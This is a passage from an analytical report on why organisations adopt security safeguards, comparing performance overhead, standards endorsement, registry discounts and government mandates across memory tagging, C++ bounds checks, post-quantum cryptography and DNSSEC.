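The owners of many busy databases thus accepted an overhead of nearly twice the supposed 10% limit, although no standards body had endorsed the patch and no regulator had required it. They had no fix with less overhead, and the danger was unusually large, especially for cloud companies that run several customers' programs on one machine. This raised the firm's own benefit *b* in the adoption inequality. An explanation based on overhead alone, in which tolerance stays roughly constant, can't account for their accepting so much. Defaults mattered too, since Linux administrators had to take action to switch the patch off.

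Later that year Linux developers turned on a further Spectre defence, which stops two programs on the same processor core from influencing each other's predictions. Some workloads lost up to half their speed, and Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, objected to turning it on for everyone. Within weeks the developers restricted it to programs that enabled it or ran in a certain kind of sandbox (a restricted environment for risky code). In 2022 they also stopped applying it automatically to the sandboxed programs.

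The Linux developers adopted this defence before they knew its overhead, and withdrew it from most programs once they found out. The attack and the people deciding were the same, so the reversal is good evidence that overhead affects adoption. One Spectre variant never got a general fix in consumer operating systems. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, an engineering article from September 2025, the available general defences had a "prohibitive CPU cost".

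### Memory tagging

Memory tagging moves the check into the processor. In the version the chip designer Arm published in 2019, the processor attaches one of 16 tags to every 16 bytes of memory, and each pointer carries the tag of the data it should reach. If the tags don't match, the processor reports an error. Tags are usually random, so a stray pointer has a 15 in 16 chance of being caught.

The processor can check the tag before it completes each access, or record a mismatch and let the operating system handle it slightly later. Delayed checks are usually faster, but they give an attacker a short time to act. Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice*, measured both methods on real chips with SPEC, a standard set of test programs.

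| Processor | SPEC edition | Slowdown, immediate checks | Slowdown, delayed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 8, fastest core | 2006 | 56% | 8% |
| Google Pixel 8, middle core | 2006 | 23% | 18% |
| Google Pixel 8, low-power core | 2006 | 14% | 8% |
| AmpereOne server chip | 2006 | 10% | not offered |
| AmpereOne server chip | 2017 | 3% | not offered |
| Apple M5 | 2017 | 2% | not offered |

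Some programs slow down far more than the average. One took 6.64 times as long on the Pixel's fastest core, which must finish checking each write before starting the next. The gap between Google's phone and Apple's chip is also smaller than it appears in the table, since switching to the newer edition of the tests was enough to reduce the AmpereOne result from 10% to 3%.

Apple made some of its decisions about tagging before the overhead was low, although adoption appears at first to follow overhead closely. Apple switches tagging on for everyone, while Google, according to Apple, offers it to users who opt in to a programme for people at risk of attack. Apple first decided that checks must be immediate, continuous and on by default, and rejected the delayed mode because it gives attackers time. It then worked out how many checks its operating system would need and designed its chips to meet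 that demand. The whole effort took about five years.

Apple wanted to preserve the phone's performance and would probably not have accepted a 56% slowdown. Its engineers tagged only the smaller pieces of data that its other protections couldn't defend. Noh and his colleagues found that leaving large pieces untagged can greatly reduce the slowdown, which fell from 29% to 8% in their worst M5 test. So Apple was unusually willing to pay for a fast safeguard, though it may have been no more willing than other companies to accept slow phones. Some of the overhead was shifted to development spending, chip area and memory. Apple could make this choice alone because it designs both the processor and the operating system. It now lists the protection as always on for devices with A19 or M5 processors or later.

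Suppliers can also reach different decisions about the same hardware. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025) mentions that GrapheneOS, an alternative operating system popular on Pixel phones, was already using similar protection. Its developers may have chosen differently from Google because of their users, since people who replace their phone's operating system for security will probably put up with more inconvenience than most.

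Some of the overhead was accidental. Noh and colleagues traced a slowdown of up to 40% in Memcached, which many websites use to store data temporarily, to unnecessary tag checks in Linux. A software change cut the slowdown to about 5%. They also found a fault in how the AmpereOne passes recently written data to later instructions, and its maker says it has fixed this in the next generation. A company that judged tagging by early measurements might reject it because of faults that engineers could remove.

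A 10% slowdown still appears as a limit in this work. Firefox isolates the component that reads XML, a common document format, and could prevent one kind of attack by copying all the data the component produces. Copying slows XML processing by 10%, which Noh and his colleagues describe as too slow to deploy, although the slowdown across the whole browser would be smaller. Locking the data with tags instead caused a slowdown of about 5% on the AmpereOne but roughly 40% on the Pixels' fastest cores.

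### Bounds checks at Google

Google has added run-time checks to the C++ standard library, a collection of ready-made components that most C++ programs use. The checks stop a program if it tries to access the eleventh item in a list of ten. They address only errors of this kind, called spatial errors, but Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) attributes 40% of the memory-error exploits that attackers used in the previous decade to such errors.

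The average overhead was 0.30%, and the checks found more than 1,000 bugs. Google still describes the computing resources it needed as substantial. For a company with a million fully occupied servers, an overhead of 0.30% would use the capacity of 3,000 machines. Google's engineers first turned on the checks in tests, which uncovered hundreds of bugs, and then in trial systems, so that developers could adapt before the checks reached users.

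It is hard to tell whether Google adopted the checks because their overhead was low, or whether the overhead became low because Google had decided to adopt them. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) includes performance work among the tasks that the change required, so Google had committed engineers to the project before the overhead reached its final level. But Google owned the software, paid for the servers and could measure the result before extending the checks to users, so it didn't need a standards body to tell it what protection it would get for a 0.30% overhead.

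C++26, the 2026 edition of the language standard, includes a hardened library with checks of this kind, but it came after Google and Apple had adopted them. Dargo (2026), in *C++26*, observes that all three major versions of the library already offered the checks, in inconsistent forms, and that Google's results were the strongest argument for the proposal. Herb Sutter, a long-time leader of C++ standardisation, recommends the feature by citing its use across Apple's platforms and Google's services. In this case, successful deployment at low overhead led to endorsement. The standard can't be the reason Google and Apple adopted the checks, though it may still spread them to smaller companies.

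### Buyers who cannot name what they want

Watson and colleagues suspect instead that a market failure slows the spread of stronger protections. A software company that makes its products safer pays at once, and its engineers have less time for features that customers want. If it does nothing, the damage comes later and falls mostly on others, such as a hospital whose computers stop working. They compare the thriving trade in add-on security products to the kits that drivers once bought to fix badly designed cars.

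Buyers could change this by paying more for safer software, but they have trouble specifying what they want. In early 2025 Watson and his colleagues found no widely adopted, vendor-neutral way to request even stack cookies or address randomisation. A buyer willing to pay extra for stronger protection couldn't easily describe it in a contract or check that the seller had delivered it. Sellers who can't prove that their products are safer have little reason to bear the cost of protecting them.

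They propose to begin with shared definitions, levels of protection and guidance on how to use each technology. Laboratories could then test products against the definitions. A government department could require "strong memory safety" in a contract without favouring one supplier, and a company could meet the requirement with Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, or with CHERI, a hardware design that attaches limits to every pointer. Insurers and regulators could later use the same terms. One of the authors' sample rules would require strong memory safety in all networking equipment shipped after 2034.

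This gives standards a role that the endorsement explanation leaves out. A standard can help by letting buyers identify a safer product, whether or not anyone regards it as the proper thing to buy. The later steps are enforcement, which the standard makes possible but which depends on organisations that can refuse a contract, deny insurance or ban a product.

The proposal describes a mechanism in detail but offers few tests of it. It calls the market failure "potential" and leaves a detailed analysis to others. Several of its authors work on CHERI, which would benefit from buyers who demand strong protection, and others work for Google, Microsoft and Arm. The successes it cites also happened without the standard it says is missing. Google wrote most of the new code in Android 13 in memory-safe languages, and the internet company Cloudflare found that a Rust replacement for one of its main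 programs was faster as well as safer. However, these companies could assess the technology themselves, and the argument mainly concerns buyers who can't.

Endorsement alone has a mixed record with software defences. US security agencies and the White House urged the industry to adopt memory-safe technology between 2022 and 2024, but Watson and his colleagues still described adoption as slow in 2025. That is a short time to replace software, and some companies may have started projects that outsiders can't yet see. Watson and his colleagues expect near-universal adoption in new security-critical systems only by 2037, and in other new systems by 2047.

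They also warn against waiting for cheaper methods. If every company expects research to reduce the cost, each has a reason to postpone adoption, and users could remain exposed for decades. But they think premature requirements could discredit the whole effort, so they want regulators to announce requirements well in advance and enforce them only once suitable products are widely available. The early announcement would also give suppliers a reason to develop cheaper products.

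With C++26, a buyer can now ask for software that uses the language's hardened library, and the request means the same thing to every supplier. But the hardening applies only to C++ and mainly to bounds checks on common operations. A buyer can't use it to compare a C++ product with one written in Rust or protected by CHERI, or to demand protection against temporal errors.

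## Post-quantum encryption and signatures, standardised together at different costs

In August 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, published standards for cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. They include a method of key agreement, which lets a browser and a website choose a secret key, and methods of signing, which let the website prove its identity. NIST chose them all through the same competition, but the signatures add far more data to a web connection than the key agreement does. Most web traffic from people now uses the new key agreement, while websites have barely begun to use the new signatures. This is close to a natural experiment in which the amount of added data varied while NIST's endorsement stayed nearly the same.

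### What quantum computers threaten

A browser and a website open a secure connection with a short exchange of messages called a handshake. In the key agreement step, each sends the other a number, and both combine what they have into a shared key that an eavesdropper can't work out. They encrypt everything else with that key.

Key agreement doesn't show whose website the browser has reached, so the site also sends a certificate. In it, a certificate authority (an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a site) vouches for the site's public key. The site signs the handshake with the matching private key, and the browser checks the signature.

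The usual methods for encryption and signatures depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that a large enough quantum computer could use to solve them. Nobody is known to have built one that large, and engineers call the day somebody does "Q-day".

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it after Q-day. Anyone whose secrets must last ten years therefore needs post-quantum key agreement long before then. Signatures are less urgent because a browser checks them during the handshake, so an attacker who learns to forge them in 2035 can't impersonate a bank in 2026.

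NIST's standard for key agreement is ML-KEM, and its main standard for signatures is ML-DSA. It also published SLH-DSA, a bulkier and slower signature method based on different mathematics, in case someone breaks ML-DSA.

### The overhead of each

In X25519, the most common older method of key agreement, each side sends 32 bytes. With ML-KEM-768, the version most websites use, the browser sends 1,184 bytes and the site replies with 1,088. Websites generally run both methods together, which adds about 1,100 bytes each way.

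Signatures take up more space partly because a connection needs several of them. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), a first visit to the company's own website involves five signatures and two public keys. Three of the signatures form a chain from the certificate authority to the site. The other two come from public logs of certificates, which help outsiders notice a fraudulent one. With ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, a signature takes 2,420 bytes and a public key 1,312, so the total is

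5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 12,100 + 2,624 = 14,724 bytes

The older signatures and keys are much smaller, and Cloudflare estimates that replacing them with post-quantum ones adds about 15 kB. That is more than 13 times what ML-KEM adds to the site's side of the handshake.

*Post-quantum key establishment, ten years later* (Ristic, 2026) recounts that Google reported in 2024 that the new key agreement lengthened handshakes by a median of 4%. Chrome's developers aim to keep the total slowdown below 10%. Cloudflare estimated that 9 kB of extra certificate data would slow handshakes by about 15%. Beyond 10 kB, the delay rises steeply because the server has to wait for a reply before sending the rest. Some network equipment also fails altogether beyond that size.

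If Chrome's 10% limit covers both upgrades, 6 percentage points remain for signatures. At Cloudflare's estimated rate, that leaves room for about 3.6 kB, roughly a quarter of what ML-DSA-44 needs.

Engineers disagree about whether the handshake is the right thing to measure. Amazon researchers argued in 2024 that the delay is negligible relative to the total time of a connection that carries hundreds of kilobytes. Cloudflare replied with figures from its own traffic. On new connections that use QUIC, a protocol common in browsers, the server sends 583 kB on average, but the median is 8.1 kB. An extra 15 kB would therefore increase the data sent by less than 3% on the average connection and by about 185% on the median one.

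Cloudflare could carry all the extra data with 0.5% of its network capacity. Most of the overhead would fall on visitors, especially those with a weak phone signal, for whom a slower handshake can stop the page from loading.

### Who has adopted what

About 2% of connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum key agreement in early 2024. By October 2025, more than half of the traffic from people rather than automated programs used it, and by August 2026 about 71% did. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) gives the latest figure, 73% in December 2026.

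The comparable figure for signatures is about zero. In October 2025 no public website used a post-quantum certificate, and GeekRadar reports that the connections in the 73% still rely on older certificates. Post-quantum signatures are starting to be used elsewhere. For example, Cloudflare now checks ML-DSA-44 signatures in its public service for looking up internet addresses.

Even key agreement has spread unevenly. When somebody visits a site that uses Cloudflare, the company often has to fetch the page from the site owner's machine, called the origin server. Only 3.7% of origin servers supported the new key agreement in October 2025, and about 11% did in August 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 71%, which Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* gives as a share of requests rather than servers. A few popular browsers make most of those requests.

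F5, a networking company, scanned the million most popular websites in 2025 and tested their support for key agreement.

| Websites | Share supporting post-quantum key agreement |
|---|---|
| 100 most popular | 44% |
| All that responded | 8.6% |
| Healthcare | 8.5% |
| Government | 7.1% |
| Banks | 3% (4 of 145) |

These figures are now out of date, but the ranking is still informative. Banks and governments hold more secrets worth recording than most organisations. They had the same standard and much the same overhead as everybody else, so neither endorsement nor overhead explains why they lagged behind. F5 noticed that many small sites had the protection because a hosting company such as Shopify had switched it on for them. Banks probably run more of their own systems, some of them old.

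### Which endorsement came before deployment

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2016 | Google begins testing post-quantum key agreement in Chrome |
| 2018 or 2019 | Google and Cloudflare test two further methods |
| July 2022 | NIST selects the methods that become ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
| October 2022 | Cloudflare turns on an early version of ML-KEM for nearly all customers' sites |
| March 2024 | Chrome turns it on by default on desktop computers |
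| August 2024 | NIST publishes the final standards |
| November 2024 | Chrome on Android and Firefox on desktop computers turn it on by default |
| October 2025 | Apple begins turning it on by default |
| August 2026 | The IETF, which standardises internet protocols, publishes the last document needed |

(Cloudflare dates the start of the joint test to June 2018, and Ristic to late 2019.)

Cloudflare deployed the new key agreement three months after NIST selected it and almost two years before the final standard. Most of the traffic already used the method by the time the IETF finished its documents. So if an endorsement caused the deployment, it was NIST's selection rather than the formal standards.

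They may not have needed even the announcement. Cloudflare believes that Chrome would have begun its rollout about five years earlier if some network equipment hadn't failed when the browser's first message didn't fit in one packet. That would have been around 2019, three years before NIST made its choice. If Cloudflare is right, the main obstacle was compatibility, as it was for several of the software defences.

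But NIST's selection gave companies information that few of them could have produced themselves. One of the two methods in the joint test was SIKE, which researchers completely broke in 2022. Companies can easily measure how fast a program runs, but an insecure algorithm can look sound for years. So a company may follow NIST because it trusts the institute's judgement of security, even if it doesn't care whether customers regard the method as proper.

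Agreement on technical details also helped. Goldberg and Voci, in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, compare the web with IPsec, a set of protocols that companies use to link their networks. Web engineers agreed on one way to combine X25519 with ML-KEM, and deployment followed quickly. IPsec suppliers had no common version, so they sold incompatible products, which delayed adoption by years. NIST's endorsement of ML-KEM applied equally to both. However, IPsec often runs on specialised hardware, which is probably harder to update than a browser, so the lack of a common version may not explain the whole delay.

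### Other reasons for the gap

Key agreement and signatures differ in more than overhead, so the gap in adoption doesn't measure the effect of overhead alone. One difference is urgency. While Q-day seems distant, a company gains almost nothing by changing its signatures (its own benefit *b* in the adoption inequality is close to zero), so it might put off the work even if the new signatures added no data.

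Migration became more urgent in 2026, although the size of the signatures did not change. Google found a much faster quantum method of breaking a common type of encryption, and the company Oratomic estimated that a quantum computer with only 10,000 qubits (its basic units) could break it. *Cloudflare Joins Google* (2026) reports that on 25 March Google set itself a 2029 deadline for its whole migration. Cloudflare (2026) adopted the same deadline on 7 April and made signatures its priority.

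Even then, Cloudflare didn't plan to send visitors the full 15 kB. It scheduled ordinary ML-DSA signatures for its connections to origin servers by mid-2026, but planned to wait another year to give visitors a more compact type of certificate. Cloudflare delayed where the overhead mattered most, although the danger and the endorsed algorithm were the same for both kinds of connection. This is some of the best evidence here that overhead slows adoption, though Cloudflare also depends more on others to change visitors' connections.

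Another difference is that more organisations have to act for signatures than for key agreement. A browser and a server can each add support for key agreement independently, and they start using it once both have it. A new certificate also requires certificate authorities to replace and audit their signing hardware, an industry forum to approve the algorithm, and browsers to trust the result. Servers then need a second certificate for older browsers.

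Chrome's developers wanted to solve the size problem before accepting post-quantum certificates, so even a website willing to accept the full overhead couldn't get a certificate that all major browsers trusted. The absence of such certificates is therefore weak evidence of how much overhead websites would tolerate. It is better evidence of how much Chrome's developers would tolerate, since they decide which certificates Chrome accepts.

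Defaults also matter, because most people who use post-quantum key agreement got it through a browser update and have never heard of it. In F5's data from 2025, 93% of requests from Chrome could use it, but only 57% of all requests could, because Apple's Safari didn't support it. After Apple began switching it on that October, the share of Cloudflare's traffic using it rose from just over half to more than 65% in six months. Origin servers have lagged partly because thousands of separate owners have to update them.

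Performance can also affect defaults. Chrome enabled the new key agreement on Android eight months later than on desktop. Cloudflare attributes the delay to the key agreement's greater effect on slow mobile connections. The company, algorithm and threat were the same, but NIST published the final standard between the two dates, which may also have influenced the Android decision. For signatures, Cloudflare expects the vast majority of sites to leave post-quantum versions disabled unless they perform almost as well as today's, so it wants to make those versions fast enough to enable by default.

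### Endorsers who disagree

The web's method of key agreement is called a hybrid because it makes the secret key from both X25519 and ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both. Engineers like this because ML-KEM is relatively new and because programmers can implement a sound algorithm badly. Many implementations of an early version of ML-KEM, including Cloudflare's, leaked information through the time their calculations took.

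The US National Security Agency (NSA) prefers key agreement that uses ML-KEM alone, without a hybrid. This preference has divided the IETF since the agency published its requirements for national security systems in September 2022. According to Ristic, some engineers want the IETF to describe ML-KEM alone in a public document, because the agency's suppliers will use it anyway and need a common specification. Others object that publication would lend legitimacy to a less safe method. The compromise under discussion in August 2026 was to publish the document for information only and mark the method as not recommended.

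Overhead has little to do with this dispute. X25519 adds 64 bytes to the 2,272 that ML-KEM-768 needs, an increase of less than 3%, and is fast to compute. Web companies have followed the IETF's engineers, many of whom they employ, while suppliers of national security systems have a strong reason to follow the NSA, which sets their requirements. Some browsers support both but prefer the hybrid.

When recognised bodies disagree, the effect of endorsement on adoption depends on which body an organisation trusts or has to satisfy. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA, partly because of its role in an earlier NIST standard. Engineers would also not have argued so long over a document that would carry no penalty unless they believed endorsement affects adoption, although they could be wrong.

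In November 2026 Anthropic published results that both sides can cite about lattices, the structures on which ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) points out that the attacks need quantum computers that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. But Anthropic wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), which is a reason to keep X25519 as a second layer of protection.

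### The deadlines of 2026

Governments have since added enforcement. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, requires federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. National security systems follow a separate timetable. The previous target for the whole government was 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026).

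The order also directs officials to propose a rule requiring federal contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030. Goldberg and Voci, writing for Cloudflare, think this may be the order's most important part, because a supplier that adapts a product for the government will probably sell the same product to hospitals and banks.

The order can't have caused the spread of post-quantum key agreement on the web, since more than 65% of Cloudflare's human traffic already used it by April. Earlier government timetables may have encouraged some suppliers, but they didn't bind browser makers, so this safeguard, which has a small overhead, spread without much enforcement.

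Signatures will be a harder test of enforcement than encryption, because they add over 13 times as much data to a web connection and the government has allowed only one extra year for them. If agencies adopt full-size signatures by 2031 after years of declining to, that will be good evidence that enforcement raises the overhead organisations tolerate. If a smaller signature becomes available first, it will be hard to tell whether agencies adopted it because of the deadline or because of its smaller size.

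Agencies might also comply in name only. Goldberg and Voci point out that the order doesn't define "transition". An agency could add ML-KEM to a system that still accepts the old method and report success, even though an attacker could force connections back to that method.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster transition to post-quantum cryptography the same day. NIST told organisations a day later to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, and Cloudflare moved its own deadline from 2029 to the end of 2027.

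The companies may know more than the public does, so this may not be the rapid response to endorsement that it looks like. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the agencies haven't named the affected algorithms and that Cloudflare's chief executive says the company received a briefing. Cloudflare may have changed its plans because of what it learned about the danger, and might have done so without any public statement.

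### Smaller signatures

Researchers have meanwhile looked for signatures that take up less space. Cloudflare compared several combinations in 2025.

| Signature methods | Extra data | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-44 throughout | 15 kB | size |
| ML-DSA-44 and UOV | 10 kB | UOV not standardised |
| ML-DSA-44 and FN-DSA-512 | 7 kB | FN-DSA not yet standardised, hard to program safely |
| MAYO | 4.3 kB | not standardised, needs more study |
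| SNOVA | 2.1 kB | not standardised, weakened by several attacks |

Websites haven't adopted the methods with less overhead, as the endorsement explanation would predict for methods without a standard. But they have good reason to wait anyway. NIST received 40 new signature proposals for review in July 2023, and researchers had completely broken ten of them by the following February. NIST also endorsed ML-DSA slightly less strongly than ML-KEM, because it invited new signature proposals even before it had published the signature standards, which gave companies a reason to hope for smaller signatures.

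Merkle tree certificates, which Cloudflare and Chrome's developers are testing, keep ML-DSA but use fewer signatures. A certificate authority collects many certificates in a log and computes a short fingerprint of each. It combines the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single fingerprint represents the whole collection. The authority signs only that fingerprint, and browsers download it in advance.

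To prove that its certificate belongs to the collection, a website sends the fingerprints needed to repeat the calculation, one for each round of pairing. A million certificates need 20 rounds, and at 32 bytes per fingerprint the proof takes 640 bytes. Cloudflare expects proofs to stay under 800 bytes. The site still has to send its own public key and sign the handshake, so the total is at most

2,420 + 1,312 + 800 = 4,532 bytes

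or less than a third of the 14,724 bytes needed with ordinary certificates. Browsers that haven't downloaded the signed fingerprint need a longer certificate with the large signatures included.

Cloudflare thinks this could make post-quantum connections faster than today's. If it does, their adoption won't show how much overhead websites will tolerate. The company has completed a trial with Chrome and aims to be ready to issue the certificates by the end of March 2027, but it still needs Chrome's approval before the browser will trust them.

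## Discounts, mandates and browser warnings in internet security

In the move to post-quantum cryptography, NIST's endorsement stayed nearly constant while the overhead varied. Four older changes in internet security allow a different comparison, because recognised bodies had endorsed each safeguard for years before anyone lowered the price of adopting it or began to penalise those who hadn't.

### DNSSEC and who has to act

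The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a machine. Its original design gives no way to check an answer, so an attacker who plants a false one can send a bank's customers to a copy of its website. DNSSEC, introduced in 1997, adds digital signatures. Whoever runs the DNS for example.com signs its records and places a fingerprint of the signing key in the .com directory, one level up. The .com directory is signed too, and so on to the top of the system, so an internet provider can check the whole chain for its users. If the fingerprint is missing, the chain breaks and nobody can rely on the signatures.

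Website owners rarely do this themselves. A registry runs each domain ending, such as .com or .nl, and registrars sell names under it to the public. Registrars often run their customers' DNS, and only registrars can submit the fingerprint to the registry. One large registrar can therefore protect hundreds of thousands of domains with a single decision.

ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system worldwide, has called for full deployment of DNSSEC since 2010, according to *DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Record Automation* (2026), a report from its security committee, SSAC. The call applied equally to every domain ending, but adoption varied widely among them. The table gives figures for the end of 2016 from *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, a study by Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues presented at the 2017 Internet Measurement Conference.

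| Ending | Domains | Share with signing keys | Discount for registrars |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 118.1 million | 0.7% | no |
| .net | 13.8 million | 1.0% | no |
| .org | 9.7 million | 1.1% | no |
| .nl (Netherlands) | 5.7 million | 51.6% | yes |
| .se (Sweden) | 1.4 million | 46.7% | yes |

### A discount of a few per cent

The discounts were small. Chung and colleagues report €0.28 a year for each correctly signed .nl domain and 10 kronor (about $1.10) for each .se domain. Toet's 2012 presentation for the Dutch registry SIDN, *DNSSEC for .nl*, put the Dutch discount at about 8%, which is consistent with €0.28 off a wholesale price of €3.68. Henneke's 2019 SIDN presentation, also titled *DNSSEC for .nl*, gives €0.20.

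These sums matter only to a company with many domains. The largest registrar on Henneke's list had signed 403,171 domains, which would earn it about €113,000 a year at €0.28 each. A registrar with 1,000 domains would earn €280, probably less than the first few days' work would cost.

SIDN had first tried persuasion. When it surveyed registrars, they rated the importance of DNSSEC at 7.2 out of 10 but their own readiness at 4.9, and said they mainly lacked knowledge. SIDN planned to teach them and to sign at most 10,000 prominent domains. In early 2011 it concluded that the knowledge gap was fairly easy to close and that the initial investment was the bigger obstacle. It therefore copied the Swedish registry and offered a two-year discount from 1 July 2012, set high enough to cover the registrars' investment.

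CENTR's *More than one million .nl domain names secured with DNSSEC* (2012) reported that the Netherlands had more than a million signed domains by 10 September. SIDN had forecast that the count would rise from 469 to about 937,000 over the launch period, but it actually rose from 766 to about 1.5 million.

Sweden had started earlier and charged for the service. The fee was 240 kronor (€26) a year in 2007 and 80 kronor in 2008 (Hagnell, 2008). Few customers wanted it even at the lower price, and by early 2011 only 4,299 .se domains had signatures. By the end of that year the number had risen to 171,650, according to .SE's *Annual Report 2011*, which credits a December campaign with registrars. One hosting company, Binero, accounted for about 60% of the increase. *DNSSEC deployment in Sweden* (Jensen, 2011), dated 28 December, announced that Binero had just signed slightly more than 100,000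 domains. .SE's *How do we do it?* (2014) describes the 10-kronor discount as a reward for registrars who used its campaign offers, and mentions technical help for one of the largest.

The Dutch figures alone can't separate the effect of the discount from that of other changes. SIDN let registrars automate signing from 15 May 2012, and in June the Dutch government put DNSSEC on a list of standards that its agencies must adopt or explain why not. The discount followed in July. SIDN's staff also contacted each of the most promising large registrars about 25 times a year, and Toet mentions fierce competition between these companies. Automation in particular reduced the work of signing, so some of the rise could have happened without the discount.

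### What registrars did where nobody paid them

Chung and his colleagues found better evidence by comparing how the same registrar treated different domain endings. They bought domains from 30 registrars, tried to set up DNSSEC as an ordinary customer would, and combined the results with daily scans of every domain under the five endings.

Loopia, a Swedish registrar, created keys and signatures for its customers' .com domains but submitted the fingerprints needed to make them work only for .se domains. KPN, a Dutch company, submitted fingerprints only for .nl domains. Both companies had already done most of the work for the domains they weren't paid to secure, but skipped this last step.

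Loopia and KPN could complete the chain, but did so automatically only where they would earn a discount. They sold .com domains through a partner company that might not have been able to submit the fingerprints, but both supplied the fingerprints when the researchers moved their test domains to their own DNS servers and asked for them. Because the endorsement, the company and most of the technology were the same with and without the discount, this is some of the clearest evidence that payment affected adoption. However, neither company gave the researchers a precise explanation.

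Other registrars showed weaker versions of the pattern. Antagonist had fully protected 95.4% of its .nl domains and 52.7% of its domains under the three general endings. The figures for Binero were 92.9% in .se and 37.8% elsewhere. Antagonist's gap was closing because it had switched to a .com partner that supported DNSSEC, but each domain could move only when its registration came up for renewal.

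PCExtreme, another Dutch registrar, is the main counterexample. In March 2015 the share of its .com, .net and .org domains with full protection jumped from 0.44% to 98.3% in ten days, although nobody paid it to protect them. Once a company has built a signing system to earn a discount, extending it to other domains may cost very little. SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* reports that signing under .com and .eu rose after the registrar TransIP turned on DNSSEC to earn the .nl discount.

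The price to customers seems to matter too. Among the 20 most popular registrars, only three offered DNSSEC on domains whose DNS they ran. GoDaddy charged $35 a year for it, and 0.02% of its domains had it. OVH offered it free to customers who asked, and 25.9% of its domains had it. The companies have different customers, so price may not explain the whole difference. Even a free service can take too much effort to set up. Cloudflare's customers had to copy the fingerprint to their registrar themselves, and about 40% of those who turned on DNSSEC never did.

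### Whether the discounted signatures were secure

A registrar that signs domains with DNSSEC to earn a discount may do only what the discount requires. Le, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Economic incentives on DNSSEC deployment* by comparing large DNS operators, which could earn a worthwhile sum, with small ones, which couldn't. The large operators together ran 80% of the domains under each top-level domain. Van Rijswijk-Deij's talk on the study, *DNSSEC Operational Practices*, gives the results for July 2017.

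| Ending | Signed, large operators | Signed, small operators | Keys replaced as advised, large | Keys replaced as advised, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .nl | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8% | 39% |
| .se | 62.8% | 4.8% | 6% | 43% |
| .com | 0.8% | 1.0% | not given | not given |

Large operators signed a far greater share of their domains than small ones did, but only where registries offered a discount. National enthusiasm for security doesn't easily explain this, since it should have affected small operators too. Large companies can also automate more easily, which might explain the gap, but this didn't lead them to sign more .com domains.

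The last two columns cover NIST's advice to replace signing keys regularly. For the most common type of key, NIST recommended a new one every 90 days, to give attackers less time to work it out. Most domains that failed this test had kept the same key throughout the study, which lasted 14 months in Sweden and nearly 18 in the Netherlands. Large operators did much better on key length, although 23% of their .nl domains used a signing algorithm that NIST didn't recommend.

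The registries checked every signed domain daily and could withhold the discount from registrars with too many errors, but they didn't require new keys. Replacing keys is laborious, and a mistake can make a website unreachable. The operators thus met the conditions for the discount but mostly ignored advice that carried no reward. Their adoption was still more than symbolic, because a signature made with an old key stops most forgeries. In this case, endorsement added little to a safeguard that the companies had already installed.

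### When the payments shrink, and when they don't work

In Norway, the registry introduced DNSSEC in late 2014 with a 10% discount, free training and permission for registrars to sign domains without asking each customer. Within months, 54% of .no domains were signed. SIDN's account quotes the Norwegian registry's chief executive as saying that the share stayed at that level, although the regular discounts lasted only two years. This makes sense if the main cost was the initial investment, because registrars would then need a discount to start but gain little by dismantling a system that worked.

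SIDN has also scaled back its DNSSEC discount without an obvious decline in signing, but registrars still had a financial reason to sign. SIDN's *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security* explains that from 2023 a registrar had to sign a minimum share of its domains to qualify for any of the registry's other payments.

One of those payments, for adding a security.txt file, provides a recent test. The file tells researchers whom to contact if they find a flaw in a website, and it costs almost nothing to add. The share of .nl websites with a valid file rose from 2.1% to 2.7% during 2024. SIDN began paying for the files in 2025, and by January 2026 the share was 12.9%, according to SIDN's *Annual Report 2025*.

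Payments have done less for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Wullink (2019), in *Incentivizing the adoption of (new) standards*, lists a discount of 20 cents per domain, the same as Henneke's figure for DNSSEC. But the number of .nl domains reachable through IPv6 fell from 2.73 million in January 2024 to 2.54 million two years later. A small payment seems to work when it covers most of the cost, but IPv6 may require changes to a whole network.

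### The .gov mandate and today's figures

The US government used a mandate instead of a discount. In August 2008 the White House budget office told federal agencies to sign their .gov domains with DNSSEC by December 2009. Shortly after the deadline, the supplier Secure64 found signatures at only about 20% of the agencies it checked. In 2017 a review by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, found DNSSEC on about 90% of the federal websites it tested.

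The mandate was therefore slower than the Dutch discount but eventually reached a larger share of its targets. The speed comparison is a little unfair, because agencies had to begin when few tools could automate the work. It's also unclear how much the order relied on a threat. It set no fine, but an agency that ignores the budget office risks trouble with the people who review its spending.

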